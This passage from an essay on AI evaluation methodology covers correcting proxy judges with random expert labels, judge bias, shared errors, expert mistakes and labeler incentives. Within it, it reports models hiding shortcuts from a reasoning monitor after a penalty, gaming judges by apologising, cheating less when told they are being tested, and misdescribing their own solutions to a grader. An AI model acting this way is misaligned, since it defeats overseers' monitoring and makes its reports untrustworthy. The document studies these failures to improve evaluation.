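| Proxy's rate | 36% | 10% |
| Proxy's rate with the old correction | 30% | 4% |

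The system has improved a little, but the old correction makes it look almost flawless. A random sample of new outputs would show that the proxy is now 14 points too low instead of 6 points too high. With 50 expert labels from before training and 50 from after, the evaluator has about an 80% chance of detecting a change this large. New expert labels also make the estimate unbiased again, but the proxy has lost most of its value. Its correlation with the expert has fallen from 0.78 to 0.44, which lowers the highest possible efficiency factor from 2.6 to 1.2.

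Google saw something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

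If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, a monitor that counts only the shortcuts a model mentions would have caught 89. If the 26% rise reflects a real increase, there were 126 at the end, and the monitor would have caught 80. An evaluator who kept adjusting for the original 11.2% miss rate would have reported a 10% fall in shortcuts instead of a 26% rise.

This run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Models differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

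A judge with superficial preferences is easy to exploit. Ham and colleagues cite a study of 11 safety judges in which apologetic or wordy phrasing could substantially change the verdict, so a system trained against such a judge can raise its score by apologising more.

Training against a grader doesn't always change what a model aims for. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for this. At several points during reinforcement learning, they teach a model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as its users, likes, and track which side the model comes to favour. vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect that Apollo and OpenAI had found. An evaluator therefore has to measure whether the errors have shifted, using a new random expert sample for every major version. Keeping the evaluation judge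 out of training removes the most direct cause of a shift.

A model's outputs can also change when it recognises a test. In a quick experiment that peralice (2026) calls very tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Expert labels on test runs can correct a judge's verdicts on those runs, but only an expert sample from real use can show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

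### When the judge shares the system's blind spots

A model judge may miss a flaw for the same reason that the system produced it, especially if both learned from similar data. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it sets for people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met Epoch's standard for employees. A model judge could hide such a shortfall because model judges can be biased toward their own output, as Dorner and colleagues note.

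Random expert labels can correct this kind of bias as long as they cover the comparisons where it occurs. Suppose a judge prefers an AI's report to a person's in 70% of pairs, while experts do so in 40%. Experts who label a random sample of these pairs will reveal the 30-point gap. But if they labeled only pairs of AI reports, the judge might agree with them almost every time, and the correction would then be close to zero.

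A high agreement rate doesn't rule out a large bias either. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the expert on a share r of outputs can still be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction. With 90% agreement on each of two systems, one score could be 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low, so the judge's ranking is certain to be right only if the systems truly differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without expert labels, a judge would need over 99% agreement on each model to guarantee the right ranking. In a test with Llama 3 70B as the judge, which was right on 79% of the questions, the ranking of the ten best models on MMLU was badly wrong.

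Adding judges helps less when they make the same errors. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of outputs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If all three share half of their errors, the majority is wrong on 5.8%. The judges agree with each other on the shared errors, so an evaluator who sends only disagreements to the expert will never find them.

Judges may share fewer errors if they come from different developers or have information that the system lacked, such as test results or source documents. The evaluator can check for these shared errors by having the expert read a random sample of the outputs that every judge approved.

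### When the expert is wrong

The correction moves the estimate toward the expert's average, whether or not the expert is right. If the expert in the running example overlooks a fifth of all flaws, the estimate converges on 24% instead of the true 30%. Even a perfect proxy wouldn't help, because the correction would count its extra flags as false alarms and lower its 30% to 24%.

Farahat found this problem in the LinkedIn data. About 300 of the model's flags looked like false alarms when compared with the employers' own "remote" field. Farahat read the postings and found that 86% of these jobs were remote according to their text, so most of the errors were in the field. Farahat also cites a study of television advertising in which noisy human labels pulled the correction toward the wrong target.

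A hurried reader can make the same mistakes as a judge. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer reading showed that the grader was right. The model had said its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

Other information can sway a labeler too. In Farahat's audit, one person labeled some postings with the salary visible and others with it hidden. The person's "remote" labels tracked pay about three times as closely when the salary was visible, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. So experts should not see the proxy label or anything else that the analysis will relate to their labels.

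Disagreement between experts also limits precision. If each expert has a personal standard, the variance of the estimated average has two parts:

variance = (variance between experts)/(number of experts) + (variance between outputs)/(number of labels)

More labels from the same people reduce only the second part. The two software engineers in Lunghi and colleagues' study put the failure rate of the same 50 programs at 66% and 40%. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 18 points between experts, though two people give only a very rough estimate. Averaging two such experts would leave a standard error of 13 points however many programs they read, and averaging ten would leave about 6. The same number of labels is therefore better spread over more experts.

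### Why people stop checking

Many labelling tools show a person an AI's answer to correct, which makes it tempting to approve the answer without checking it. Suppose the expert in the running example does this for a random half of the outputs. The measured gap between proxy and expert shrinks from 6 points to 3, and the estimate converges on 33%. The proxy also looks much better than it is, because the correlation rises from 0.78 to 0.89 and the apparent ceiling on the efficiency factor rises from 2.6 to 4.9. The calculated standard error falls from 2.3 points to 1.8.

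Paying for accuracy becomes an expensive remedy as AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study a worker who chooses how much effort to put into each item. In a simple version, effort e runs from 0 to 1, the worker catches a share e of the AI's errors, and the effort costs the worker $10 × e². If the AI is wrong with probability p and each correct answer earns a payment R, the worker's expected gain is:

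R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − 10e²

This is largest at e = Rp/20. When errors are rare, a careless worker is nearly always right, so extra effort hardly changes the pay. To get workers to catch 80% of errors, the employer has to pay R = $16/p per correct answer.

Yin and colleagues prove that if payment is based only on accuracy, the required amount rises without limit as p approaches zero. This holds for spot checks, bonuses for passing a threshold, and rewards for agreeing with other workers. More complicated rules might slow the increase, but the required payment still has no upper limit. The model excludes fines, which would have to be just as large to have the same effect.

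Their solution is to plant errors. On a random share s of items, the tool deliberately shows a wrong AI answer, and the worker earns a bonus b for correcting it. The best effort for the worker is now e = sb/20, which no longer depends on how often the AI is wrong. With planted errors on 10% of items, a bonus of $160 is enough for workers to catch 80% of errors:

| AI error rate | Payment needed per correct answer | Expected bonus per item with planted errors |
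|---|---|---|
| 10% | $160 | $12.80 |
| 1% | $1,600 | $12.80 |
| 0.1% | $16,000 | $12.80 |

Besides the bonus, an employer has to pay for creating the planted errors and for labelling those items, and these labels don't count toward the estimate. The errors also have to look natural. The employer can alter correct AI answers, which is easy to do in large numbers, or reuse real mistakes that people have already corrected, which are harder to recognise as tests.

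If workers catch only 80% of errors, the correction is too small, so Yin and colleagues divide it by 0.8. This works if the share is known and the errors workers miss are random. If workers actually catch only 60%, dividing by 0.8 gives a correction of 4.5 points instead of 6 in the running example, and an estimate of 31.5%. The share of planted errors that workers catch is a good estimate of the real share if planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones.

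In tests, the method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on survey data and about 70% less on protein data, for equally narrow intervals. But the workers were simulated and behaved exactly as the model assumed, so these results are little evidence of how much real people would respond to the bonuses.

Hiding the AI's answer removes the temptation to copy it, but labelers may still stop checking if flaws are rare. If only 0.5% of outputs are flawed, a labeler who marks them all sound without reading them is right 99.5% of the time. Planting flawed outputs in the batch also exposes labelers who do this.

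### When do more expert labels help?

The table shows the typical error, including both bias and variance, for several of the cases above. The second column of figures shows the error with ten times as many expert and proxy labels, except in the rare-flaw case, where the proxy has already labelled all 100,000 outputs.

| Situation | Error with 180 expert labels (points) | Error with 1,800 (points) |
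|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Flaws are rare (0.5%), Neyman allocation | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Expert checks only flagged outputs, rest assumed sound | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Expert approves half the outputs unread | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Expert overlooks a fifth of the flaws | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Correction dates from before training against the proxy | 20.1 | 20.0 |

Extra labels make a large difference only in the first two cases. When flaws are rare, the error at 180 labels is small in percentage points but more than half of the 0.5% the evaluator wants to measure, so they badly need the extra labels. In the next case, the evaluator should move some labels to unflagged outputs, and in the last case, to outputs from the new system.

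An expert who overlooks flaws is in effect a proxy, and double sampling can correct the expert's labels if a better judgment exists. Suppose a panel with more time and tools re-examines a random 50 of the 180 outputs the expert labelled. Adding the average gap between panel and expert to the estimate lowers the typical error from 6.5 points to under 4, if the panel is right. If nobody can judge the outputs better than the expert, the evaluator can't measure the expert's errors and can only estimate what the expert would say.
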